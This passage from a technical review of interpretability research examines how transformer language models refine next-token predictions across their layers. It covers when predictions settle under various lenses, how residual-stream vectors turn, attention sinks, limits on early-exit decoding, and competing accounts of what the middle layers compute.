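For 11 multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues recorded when during training Pythia 12B's answer to each question stopped changing, and compared this with the layer at which the answer settled in the finished model. Questions whose answers became fixed later in training also tended to settle at later layers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 with the tuned lens, but two of the 11 were negative with the logit lens.

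A default answer could also contribute to these correlations. If the model tends to predict "positive" both early in training and in its early layers, reviews that it ends up labelling "positive" will seem easy on both measures. Calculating the correlation separately for each answer would remove this effect.

### Settling layers in newer models

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured settling layers in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model generated about 10,000 tokens from nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, always choosing the most probable token. Hu used the logit lens to find each token's settling layer, then divided that layer's number by the number of the last layer, counting the first as 0.

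The prediction settled in the top quarter of the layers for 33 percent of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and for over half in each of the other five models, including 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. If tokens settled evenly across the layers, the share would be 25 percent. The median settling layer in gpt-oss-20B was at 87 percent of the depth. In five of the six models, the mean settling layer was lower than the median, so a small number of tokens settled much earlier than the rest.

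The entropy of the lens distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rose with depth at first and then fell around the middle of the model, before the top token settled. The models therefore seem to narrow the candidates to a shortlist well before one of them stays on top, much as they did with the multiple-choice options.

The low share in Llama 3.1 8B may be partly due to repetition. In one run of 2,048 tokens, this model used only 45 different tokens because it was repeating a short loop. It was also the only model in the comparison without further training on instructions or reasoning, so the comparison cannot reliably show whether that training caused the difference. The logit lens adds uncertainty for all six models, since it can make tokens appear to settle late if the last layers change the vector's coordinates. Applying tuned lenses to the same text would show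 how much of the late settling remains.

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, measured where predictions settle for different parts of speech in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. The average "saturation layer" was 21.9 for conjunctions, about 25 for determiners and prepositions, about 27 for nouns and verbs, and 27.9 for proper nouns. The corpus contained 2,500 sentences from five sources, and the order was similar across news, scientific abstracts, stories and social media posts.

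These averages use a different definition of settling from the one above. Rathi tracked the token that actually came next in the text, whether or not the model predicted it, and looked for the first layer from which its rank stayed the same for five layers. Tokens that never met this condition counted as saturating at layer 28. Rathi excluded tokens that met it before layer 10 because the logit lens is unreliable in those layers.

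The five-layer condition strongly affects the order. A token at rank 1 can easily stay there, but one at rank 3,000 is unlikely to keep exactly the same rank for five layers. Tokens that never become stable are given a value of 28. If the saturation layer counts as one of the five, all other tokens saturate by layer 24 at the latest, so an average of 27.9 means that at most a few percent of proper nouns met the condition.

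Accuracy varies in the same direction. In 81 percent of cases, the correct verb was not the top token at any layer, compared with 33 percent for determiners. The order of the parts of speech may therefore mostly reflect how often the model predicts each one correctly.

The two studies that sorted tokens by part of speech report very different settling layers for determiners, about layer 5 of 32 in one and about layer 25 of 28 in the other. They used different models, lenses, target tokens and criteria, and one excluded early saturation, so a settling layer means little without these details.

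### Concepts that are not the next token

A middle layer's top token can differ from the final prediction because the vector contains a concept that the model uses to reach its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude models and introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces all later layers with a single matrix. The matrix describes how a small change to the vector at one layer affects the final-layer vectors at the same position and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. The lens's top tokens are words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

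For the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears neither in the text nor in the answer, "8". Replacing the "spider" component of the vectors with one for "ant" changed the answer to "6", so the model was using the concept. In a sum with several steps, the intermediate results also appeared at successively deeper layers.

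In the last few layers, the top tokens switched from such concepts to the next token. The lens also counts effects on later positions, which could contribute to this switch, but the paper reports similar results with a version limited to the current position.

Earlier layers can therefore be making progress toward the right answer even when the prediction settles late. For example, a vector whose top token is "spider" can be an intermediate step toward "8". The paper also found that the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output, tends to skip such intermediate concepts and return that output instead. For the same vector, the Jacobian lens may return "spider" and the tuned lens "8", and only "8" would count as an early match with the final prediction.

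## Does the vector stop changing once the prediction has settled?

The vector usually keeps changing direction after the prediction has settled. In Pythia-410m, fewer than one token in 200 has a vector that stops turning early, although many more predictions probably settle well before the last layer. Most of the vectors that do stop early belong to the first token of a text, and they stop for a reason unrelated to how easy the next token is to predict.

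### Looking for tokens that stop early

If a model finished processing easy tokens early, their angular change should fall to nearly zero in the middle layers while the vectors for harder tokens kept turning. Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in Pythia-410m. They treated each token's 24 angles, one per layer, as a point in 24-dimensional space and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the tokens differed most. The tokens formed two clusters when plotted along these directions.

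To interpret the clusters, Liu and colleagues added two invented tokens to the plot. One, which did not turn at all in the middle layers, landed near a cluster with 0.4 percent of the real tokens, mostly the first tokens of documents. The other, which turned by 0.45 radians (26 degrees) at each middle layer, landed near a cluster with the remaining 99.6 percent. Other model sizes and families gave similar results.

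The small cluster is far too small to contain all the easy tokens. "The" alone makes up about 5 percent of English text, and in Pythia-6.9B determiners first become the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 of 32, on average. If vectors stopped turning once these predictions settled, the cluster would probably have to be at least ten times as large.

This test can detect vectors that stop, but it could miss vectors that only slow down. A token whose vector turned by 26 degrees per layer before its prediction settled and 20 degrees afterwards would still fall in the large cluster. Liu and colleagues did not measure the layer at which each prediction settled. A finer test would compare the angles of tokens with settled predictions and tokens with unsettled predictions at the same layer.

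Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. They measured the cosine between each intermediate vector and the final one in eight models, on science, mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. In almost all the models, the cosine at a given layer varied little between tokens, so the vectors approach their final directions at a similar rate across layers whatever the token. However, the researchers don't appear to have subtracted the vectors' mean, and a large shared mean would make tokens look more alike than they are.

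### Why the first token stands still

*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) examined the first token because it often acts as an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from later positions even when it has little meaning. This behaviour begins at layer 4 in Llama 2 13B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. After that, the first token's vectors at different layers of Mistral had cosines close to 1, even when the layers were far apart. In Llama, the later layers formed groups, with cosines close to 1 within a group and about 0.8 between groups.

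For comparison, Shin and colleagues tracked the token at position 50. Its vectors were similar at neighbouring layers, but the changes added up, and the final vector had low cosine similarity to the one just after the sink appeared. They measured all vectors after the pre-attention normalisation, so differences between the layers' trained normalisation constants may account for some of this drift.

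The first token's vector barely changes direction because a few of its components become very large and the residual connection carries them forward. In Llama 3.1 8B, it peaks at 310 times the length of an ordinary vector. At that length, a perpendicular update that would turn an ordinary vector by 27 degrees turns it by less than 0.1 degrees.

A settled vector therefore doesn't mean that the next token is easy to predict. At the first position, the next token is usually hard to predict because the model has only one token of context. In some models, full stops and line breaks also act as attention sinks, which may explain the other tokens in Pythia-410m's small cluster.

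### Turning without changing the prediction

The vector can keep turning while the same token has the highest logit, for at least three reasons. Later layers may increase that token's lead, change the order of the runners-up, or add information for use at later positions.

An invented 24-layer model illustrates all three. Its only tokens are "Warsaw", "Paris" and "Kraków". Its vectors have three components, and the final normalisation gives every vector a length of 5. The logit of "Warsaw" is the first component, the logit of "Paris" is the second, and the logit of "Kraków" is the negative of the second. The third component affects no logit, but attention at later positions can read it.

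| After layer | Vector | Turn since previous row | Logits (Warsaw, Paris, Kraków) | Probability of "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (4, 3, 0) | – | 4, 3, −3 | 73% |
| 21 | (4, −3, 0) | 74° | 4, −3, 3 | 73% |
| 22 | (5, 0, 0) | 37° | 5, 0, 0 | 99% |
| 23 | (3, 0, 4) | 53° | 3, 0, 0 | 91% |

Layer 21 turns the vector by 74 degrees and replaces "Paris" with "Kraków" as the runner-up, but the probability of "Warsaw" stays the same. Layer 22 increases the lead of "Warsaw". Layer 23 writes information for later positions, which lowers the probability of "Warsaw" because the new component takes up part of the vector's fixed length. The last layer could still remove that component before the model makes its prediction. "Warsaw" ranks first throughout, so its settling layer is 20 or earlier.

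Real models also keep adjusting the probabilities. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, Hu found that the logit lens's distribution gradually approached the final one with depth. Hu also cites Lioubashevski and colleagues, who found in 2025 that lower-ranked tokens reach their final order after the top token does.

How far the vector can turn before another token overtakes the top one depends on the direction of the turn. Let $h$ be the normalised vector, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the output weights of the top token $a$ and a rival $b$. The smallest turn that makes their logits equal is $\phi$, where

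$$\sin\phi = \frac{h\cdot(w_a-w_b)}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert}$$

In the example, a turn of 8 degrees straight towards "Paris" would be enough at layer 20, but it would take 45 degrees at layer 22.

Most directions are nearly perpendicular to the one that separates any given pair of tokens. Suppose a vector in a 4,096-dimensional space is 8 degrees from the border with a rival token, then turns 26 degrees in a random direction. It would typically still be about 7 degrees from the border, give or take half a degree. Real updates aren't random, but an update has to point toward a rival token to change the top token efficiently, and most of an ordinary turn may have other effects.

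### When a small turn changes the prediction

When two tokens are nearly tied, a small turn can change the prediction. In the same three-token model, suppose the vector is (3.60, 3.47, 0), which gives "Warsaw" a probability of 53 percent and "Paris" 47 percent. Turning the vector 2 degrees, to (3.47, 3.60, 0), swaps these probabilities and changes the prediction to "Paris". The turn in the table was 37 times as large, but "Warsaw" remained the most likely token.

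The effect of such a change depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, the text now continues with "Paris", and everything after that may differ. If it samples, the two vectors give each token almost the same chance of being picked.

### Which turns affect the prediction?

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested how a vector's direction affects the prediction at different depths. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B 144 calendar problems, such as finding the month four months after January. They edited the vectors one layer at a time and recorded how the logits of the months changed.

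One kind of edit pushed the model from one answer month towards another by adding the difference between two average vectors, each taken at the last position over all prompts that led to the same answer. This worked mainly in the last third of the layers. Similar edits to the vectors of the starting month or the number of months worked mainly in the first two-thirds. The pattern was the same for problems about weekdays and clock times.

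Haim and McNamee then changed the vector's direction and length separately. Replacing the direction of the last position's vector with the average direction for another answer, while keeping its length, changed the model's preference in the last third of the layers. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any layer. This result is weaker than it looks, because all the prompts end in the same word and the average lengths for different answers may have been nearly the same.

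In these models, the final normalisation removes the final vector's length before the output weights apply, so the length affects neither the order of the tokens nor the sharpness of the distribution. The paper leaves out this step when it suggests that length only scales the logits, making the distribution sharper or flatter without reordering the tokens.

Changing only the direction of the vectors for the starting month or the number of months had little effect, even in the early layers where the ordinary edits had worked. This remains hard to explain, because every sublayer takes a normalised vector as input, so a change of direction should matter there too.

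Haim and McNamee also compared 1,000 Wikipedia passages per condition. For every pair, they measured the angle between the vectors near the end of each passage and the difference between the next-token distributions. The two were uncorrelated in the early layers but clearly correlated in the late ones. Straight-line distance between the vectors showed no such relation, and the correlation with the angle did not appear consistently when they shuffled the words. So in the early layers, a vector's direction mostly reflects something other than the prediction at its own position.

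### How the vector approaches its final direction

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied when a vector becomes closer to its own final vector than to those of other texts. They ran 1,024 web passages of 256 tokens each through six open models from the Gemma, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families. After each layer, they compared the vector at the last position with its own final vector and the 1,023 final vectors from the other passages. They called another passage's final vector a competitor if the current vector was closer to it than to its own final vector.

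From the first layer on, the vector was closer on average to its own final vector than to the average alternative. But when Mudarisov and colleagues measured straight-line distance, five of the six models still had hundreds of individual competitors through much of their depth. The number often fell earlier when they compared directions.

They ran several controls to find out where the early preference came from. Leaving out passages from the same document made almost no difference. When they compared only passages ending in the same token, the preference was weaker and more competitors remained, but it still appeared at the first layer. It also remained after they removed the part of the vector along the input token's embedding. The input token therefore contributes to the early preference, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

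In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the vector turned towards its final direction while its distance from the final vector hardly changed. This is possible because distance depends on length as well as direction. If $s$ is the length of the current vector divided by that of the final one, and $c$ is the cosine between them, then

$$\frac{\lVert h_l-h_L\rVert^2}{\lVert h_L\rVert^2}=s^2+1-2sc$$

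If $c$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while $s$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the angle between the vector and its final direction falls from 84 to 66 degrees, but the vector's distance from its final value stays the same.

As the vector turns steadily toward its final state, the number of other texts' final vectors that are closer to it in direction than its own can also drop suddenly. In a simplified model from the paper, those other vectors point in random directions. With 100 dimensions and a cosine of 0.1 between the vector and its own final state, about 160 of the 1,023 other vectors are closer. At a cosine of 0.3, only about one is, although the angle has fallen by just 12 degrees. A prediction could likewise seem to settle abruptly even if the vector changes gradually.

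The vector doesn't move in a straight line to its final state. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that on a straight path it could only lose competitors, but they found new ones appearing at later layers, even while the total number fell. This is evidence against an assumption in *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025), which argues that transformers trained with weight decay move each vector along a shortest path, or geodesic, to its final state. Under this and further assumptions, the vector becomes more similar to its final state at every layer, the predicted token's probability rises, and once a token ranks first, it stays first. The paper acknowledges that real networks may not follow such paths exactly. Even in this theory, the vector keeps turning after the prediction has settled.

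Part of the turn is away from the input token. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia sequences in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. They checked at each layer whether the lens's top five tokens included the input token or the next token in the text. The input token appeared more often in the early layers, and the next token appeared more often from around layer 17. They also compared the vectors directly with the embeddings of both tokens, and found a similar shift at different depths in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral-7B.

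The depth of this shift also varied within a text. In a sentence containing "musical chord into", at "chord" the lens showed the correct next word, "into", from layer 18. At "musical", it still showed the current word, "musical", up to layer 20. The exact point of the shift is uncertain because the lens gave mostly meaningless tokens in the middle layers.

Lys and colleagues suspected that the input token left in the stream interferes with the prediction, so they trained 150-million-parameter models with a learned gate that could weaken the residual connection. After training, the gate acted almost entirely on the last layer. Scores rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points on four text collections. This fits their idea but suggests that the interference does little harm in models of this size.

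### Early exit as a practical test

If the remaining layers no longer matter once a token is easy, a model should be able to stop early and produce nearly the same text. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), which introduced a Google method known as CALM, compared three signals:

- **Output confidence:** the difference between the probabilities of the top two tokens at the current layer.
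- **Similarity between layers:** the cosine between the current vector and the previous one.
- **A trained classifier:** a small linear model that estimates whether the current prediction agrees with the final one.

The cosine takes little compute, whereas output confidence requires multiplying the vector by the output weights at every layer. The paper reports that the three signals differ in how well they predict a safe exit. Its results don't directly apply to ordinary models, because CALM also uses special training. Google Research's *Accelerating text generation with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM)* (2022) reports that this training significantly improved the predictions of intermediate layers.

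An early-exit rule based on similarity between layers has a basic weakness, because the angle between the vectors at neighbouring layers depends on the model's depth. If this angle in Pythia were exactly inversely proportional to depth, the average cosine between neighbouring middle layers would be 0.62 in the 12-layer model and 0.94 in the 32-layer one. With a threshold of 0.9, most tokens would exit early in the deeper model and few would in the shallower one, whether or not their predictions had settled. Output confidence at least measures something about the prediction, although an intermediate layer can be confident and wrong.

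Wei and colleagues tested how much computation early exit could save if the exit rule could compare each layer's result with the final one. A practical rule couldn't do this because it would have to run all the layers first. They tried three versions, based on the cosine between vectors, the cosine between logits, and the overlap between the top ten tokens. On school mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, the rules based on vectors and top-ten overlap preserved accuracy but saved very little. The logit rule could skip many layers with a low threshold, but accuracy then fell sharply.

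They then used the logit rule on six models and chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows the average share of layers skipped on the MMLU exam and the GSM8K mathematics problems. The adaptability score combines the share of layers skipped at each possible exit with how similar the logits there are to the final logits.

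| Model | Skipped on MMLU | Skipped on GSM8K | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Even the best result, 7.26 percent of the 24 layers in gpt-oss-20B, is less than two layers per token. These figures are imprecise because each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, so a loss of 5 points means five more wrong answers.

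Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit helps newer models less. The two newer Llama models support this, but Qwen3-8B scores higher than Qwen2-7B, and gpt-oss-20B scores highest. Because gpt-oss-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, its score also fits poorly with their claim that dense models suit early exit better. They base that claim on one dense and one mixture-of-experts Qwen 3 model.

Two comparisons give more direct evidence that training matters. During Pythia-12B's training, the middle layers became less similar to the final layer. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B approached its final logits later in the network than the base version did. But larger models generally had higher adaptability scores than smaller ones from the same family, so early exit may still be useful in large dense models.

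Hu's settling layers suggest a higher limit. In the five dense models, the layers above the average settling layer contained 7 to 24 percent of the parameters, so an ideal exit rule could skip that share on average. The largest share was in Llama 3.1 8B, whose repetitive text may have made its tokens unusually easy to predict. Hu's estimate is higher partly because it requires only the top token to match, while Wei and colleagues' rule requires all the logits to be similar. Hu's estimate also does not account for what later positions lose when a token skips the upper layers.

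The two measures differ most for gpt-oss-20B. Wei and colleagues found that its logits resemble the final ones early, whereas Hu found that its predictions settle later than those of the other five models. Both findings can be right because the cosine similarity is computed over more than 200,000 logits, nearly all for tokens that have no chance of ranking first. It can stay high while the order of the leading candidates keeps changing. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that the top ten tokens fluctuated more than the logits.

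Training can make early exit more effective. *Tracing Representation Progression* trains models to minimise the average loss across layers, using the same output weights after every layer. In image models and in the language models BERT and GPT-2, this made intermediate vectors more similar to the final ones and made predictions settle earlier. The models could then exit at different layers without separate output weights for each layer.

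Another way to save computation is to have some tokens skip individual layers but still go through the rest. Shin and colleagues tested this at one layer at a time by updating only a third of the tokens and passing the others through unchanged, though later positions could still attend to them. In almost every layer after the attention sink had formed, perplexity was lower when they updated the third whose vectors were closest to perpendicular to the first token's than when they updated a random third or the opposite third. A vector's direction can therefore help identify which tokens need a particular layer, even when all the vectors are still turning.

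## What do the layers with small changes contribute?

Layers that turn the residual-stream vector only slightly still affect the model's predictions. In the Llama models, layers in the second half mostly adjust the prediction at their own position, while those in the first half also supply information to later layers and later positions. Removing the layers that turn the vector least does limited harm to performance on multiple-choice tests but severe harm in mathematics, so a small average turn doesn't show that a layer is unnecessary.

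### The first layers join pieces of words

The role of the first layers, where the vector changes most, is clearer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without the first layer, every model's predictions broke down, with the probability spread thinly over many tokens. They think this layer extends the embedding by converting each token's vector into a form the later layers can use. The layer's attention sublayer can read the embeddings of earlier tokens, so their claim that the layer's output depends only on the current token can only be approximately true.

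The next few layers combine neighbouring tokens, including the pieces of a single word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this in Llama 2 7B by splitting words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. For example, they split "poor" into "po" and "or", and checked whether the vector at "or" came to point in nearly the same direction as the vector for the whole word. It did, but not when they split "error" into "err" and "or".

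They then copied parts of a successful run into a failed one and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed. At 100 percent, the failed run would represent the other word as well as the successful run did. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53 percent of the gap. When they shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do if split after "fo", copying that attention output closed only 1 percent, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with information about the last piece.

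Copying the whole vector at a word's last token shows how early the model combines the word's tokens. This closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Going from two tokens to three delayed that point by about three layers, but each further token delayed it by less than one.

Copying from layer 0, the first layer, had no effect when the words shared their last piece, so the model starts joining the pieces in its second layer. If Llama 2 7B changes the vector's direction most in its first layer, as most dense models do, that change mainly reflects processing of the token itself.

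Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. The method only works for words that also exist as a single token, so it leaves out rare names and technical terms that are always split into several tokens.

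### What changes when a layer is skipped

Csordás and colleagues tested what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B contributes by skipping it on ten school mathematics problems:

1. They ran the model on a problem and saved the update $u_l$ of every layer at every position.
2. They ran it again without layer $k$, so that the next layer received $h_{k-1}$ instead of $h_k$ and every later layer produced a new update $u'_l$.
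3. For each later layer, they computed the relative change in its update, $\lVert u'_l - u_l\rVert / \lVert u_l\rVert$, and kept the largest value over all positions and problems.
4. They measured how far the output probabilities had moved.

In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the changes only at later positions. This separates a layer's effect on future tokens from its effect on the current one.

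Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the updates of the layers after it, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping a layer in the first half. At future positions, skipping a second-half layer had almost no effect on later updates, except for a few layers at the top, and much less effect on the predictions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers refine the current prediction largely independently of each other.

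Because these results use the largest value, a low value means that skipping the layer had little effect at any position in the ten problems. A high value could come from a single position, so the late layers' effect on the output may not be typical of ordinary tokens.

Late updates also influence later layers weakly in part because the residual stream vector is long by then, so removing one update hardly changes its direction. Later layers and the output weights both receive only this direction, yet removing a late update changed the probabilities about as much as removing an early one. Late updates may point in directions to which the output weights are especially sensitive. Skipping an early layer may also do more damage at first but leave more layers to repair it.

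A layer's effect on future tokens must fall towards the top of any transformer, because attention at later positions can use the layer's update only in the layers above it. Only the output weights use the last layer's update. But this doesn't explain why the effect is already weak just after the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, with almost 40 layers left.

The 8B and 405B versions and the instruction-tuned 70B model gave similar results. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers again had little effect on future tokens, but the early layers also hardly built on each other. It began combining information across positions at around layer 40 of 64, and one layer gathered most of the information from earlier positions.

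### How the second half refines the prediction

In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens's distribution starts to approach the final one near the middle of the model, and the overlap between their top five tokens rises sharply. This happens at about the same depth where layers lose their influence on future tokens. The logit lens can decode earlier vectors incorrectly, which might make the transition look sharper than it is, but the skipping experiments don't use a lens.

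Lad and colleagues observed a similar transition in smaller models and divided the layers into four stages:

- **Detokenization:** the early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
- **Feature engineering:** the next layers build features such as the meaning of a word in its context.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from around the middle, many components together turn these features into candidate next tokens.
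- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers remove features that no longer help and suppress unlikely tokens.

To test for the second stage, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors at each layer to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still spread its probability widely, so the vectors contained the word's meaning before it showed in the next-token prediction. This result shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

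For the third stage, Lad and colleagues looked at the output weights of individual MLP neurons. Some, called prediction neurons, strongly raise the logits of a particular set of tokens. They start to appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85 percent of the depth. The paper describes the boundaries between stages as approximate, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

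Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for every token that might come next. Csordás and colleagues still consider it wasteful for half the layers to refine these probabilities, because most tasks depend only on the top few tokens. But additional layers seem to help in practice, since deeper models performed better in their comparison of 132 base models, even when the analysis accounted for width.

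### Does a deeper model do anything new?

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new computation or to do the same computation in smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller model's.

The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so Csordás and colleagues describe the larger model as a stretched-out version of the smaller one. Layer 14 of the smaller model, for instance, would correspond to about layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model instead repeated the smaller one's work and then added something new, layer 14 should match layer 14 in both models, and the larger model's upper layers should be hard to predict.

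This experiment covers only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. Some of the matching is unavoidable, since both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same text. The best match for a layer may also miss a new feature that makes up little of the vector's length, because such a feature would barely raise the map's error even if it changed the prediction.

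### Three accounts of the middle layers

Liu and colleagues compare three accounts of what the middle layers do. Each layer could build new, more abstract features from those below it. Each layer could move the vector one small step along a smooth path. Or each layer could make its own rough estimate of the whole change, and averaging these similar estimates would partly cancel their errors.

| Account | Easy tokens | Successive updates | Deeper models | Loss due to limited depth |
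|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | Vectors stop changing early | No clear prediction | Same early layers, new ones on top | Depends on the data |
| Smooth path | Vectors keep changing | Point in similar directions | Smaller steps | About $1/L^3$ after full training |
| Averaging | Vectors keep changing | Mostly unrelated | More estimates, each with less weight | About $1/L$ |

Under averaging, if each of $L$ layers supplies a share $1/L$ of the total change, and their errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the combined error has variance $\sigma^2/L$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the extra loss is proportional to $1/L$, and doubling the number of layers halves it.

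On a smooth path, each step has a length proportional to $1/L$ and misses the curve by an amount proportional to $1/L^2$. If the errors of the $L$ steps are independent, their sum grows with $\sqrt{L}$:

$$\sqrt{L}\cdot\frac{1}{L^2} = \frac{1}{L^{3/2}}$$

Squaring this gives an extra loss proportional to $1/L^3$, so doubling the number of layers divides the extra loss by eight. If all the errors point the same way, the extra loss is proportional to $1/L^2$ instead.

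### The case for averaging

Liu and colleagues reject the new-features account because very few vectors stop changing early and because deeper Pythia models make smaller turns in their middle layers. The linear maps between the Qwen models are also evidence against it, since they show that layers match by relative depth. Of the other two accounts, they favor averaging over a smooth path because successive updates in Pythia are weakly correlated.

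They then estimated how the loss depends on depth, using results from about 200 training runs of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + E$$

where $m$ is the width, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited width, depth and data. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. This is compatible with the value of 1 that averaging predicts and far below the 3 for a fully trained smooth path. When they left the first and last layers out of the count, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

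Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks, with 6 to 48 MLP layers and no attention, to imitate a 128-layer network. When each layer of the 128-layer network had its own random weights, the exponent was close to 1, successive updates were nearly perpendicular, and deeper networks made smaller turns, much as in Pythia. When all its layers shared the same weights, the 128-layer network moved vectors along a smooth path, and the exponent rose to 3 with enough training.

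Before that, the smooth-path networks also had an exponent close to 1. It stayed near 1 longest when the outputs they had to imitate put most of the probability on a few tokens. Language models often make such predictions, and their training usually stops before the loss has reached its minimum. An exponent near 1 therefore doesn't rule out a smooth path, and the main remaining evidence against one is the weak correlation between updates. Liu and colleagues call that correlation inconclusive without a reference for comparison.

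The weak correlation doesn't count against new features either, because layers that each write a different feature would also produce nearly perpendicular updates. The experiments with small networks cannot test this account, because neither version of the 128-layer network was designed to build features in stages.

The data do little to separate the fitted effects of depth and width, because the two rose together in the Chinchilla models. Depth was roughly proportional to $m^{0.67}$, so the fitted depth term scales as about $m^{-0.8}$, close to the width term's $m^{-0.98}$. Liu and colleagues also excluded the 40 results with the highest loss, leaving 203. Most of the excluded results came from early in training, and excluding more gave similar exponents. But resampling the 203 results gave an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, a far smaller uncertainty than the 0.3 from the main fit, so it is unclear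 how precisely the data determine the exponent.

Liu and colleagues consider it possible that averaging still describes what happens within groups of layers that have different functions. They give an example from Pythia-12b, which should predict "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time. Two groups of layers mattered for recovering the answer: an earlier group that seemed to retrieve information about the building, and a later one that seemed to extract the city.

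The swapping experiments also fit this combination. Lad and colleagues found that exchanging two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than removing one. We would expect this if neighbouring layers do similar work, but it would be surprising if each layer depended on a new feature from the one just before it. Averaging within groups seems to fit the evidence best, though the evidence counts against only the simplest version of the new-features account, in which every layer adds another level of abstraction.

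### How predictable is an update?

If the middle layers only made small, regular adjustments, a simple function of the vector should predict their updates. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) tests this on DistilGPT2, four Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models, which have no attention. For each vector, Yoo found similar vectors at the same layer and used them to fit a map that predicts the vector one layer later from the current vector at that position alone.

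The predicted updates pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones. Yoo then replaced the real vector after a layer with the predicted one and ran the rest of the model. Larger prediction errors tended to change the output more. The average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the unpredicted part of the update contains much of the computation that matters for the output.

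That conclusion needs a control, because a less accurate copy of the vector should change the output more, regardless of what the error contains. Replacing the unpredicted part with a random vector of the same length would show whether its specific direction matters. The predictable part may also reflect context, since each vector already contains information from earlier positions. Still, the prediction error was often larger in the intermediate layers, which suggests that small changes in direction are not always simple.

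*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend Its Own Density* (Quemy, 2026) shows that averaging can make layers look simpler than they are. Quemy averaged the vectors in Pythia-160M over all positions with the same next token, such as every position just before "dog". An affine map (a matrix plus a fixed offset) described the updates of these averages well, with a non-affine share of about 3 percent. For individual vectors, the median share was 17 percent. An affine map could therefore reproduce a layer's average behaviour closely but describe its effect on individual tokens less accurately.

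Quemy also simulated complete paths through the layers by adding random deviations to the average updates. With new deviations at every layer, the simulated vectors were only about half as spread out as the real ones in the middle of the model. When each simulated token instead kept the deviations of one real token throughout, the spread was close to the real one except after the last layer. So a token's deviations are related from one layer to the next. This could be a problem for averaging, which works best when errors are independent, although a deviation from the average update isn't necessarily an error.

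### Removing the layers with the smallest turns

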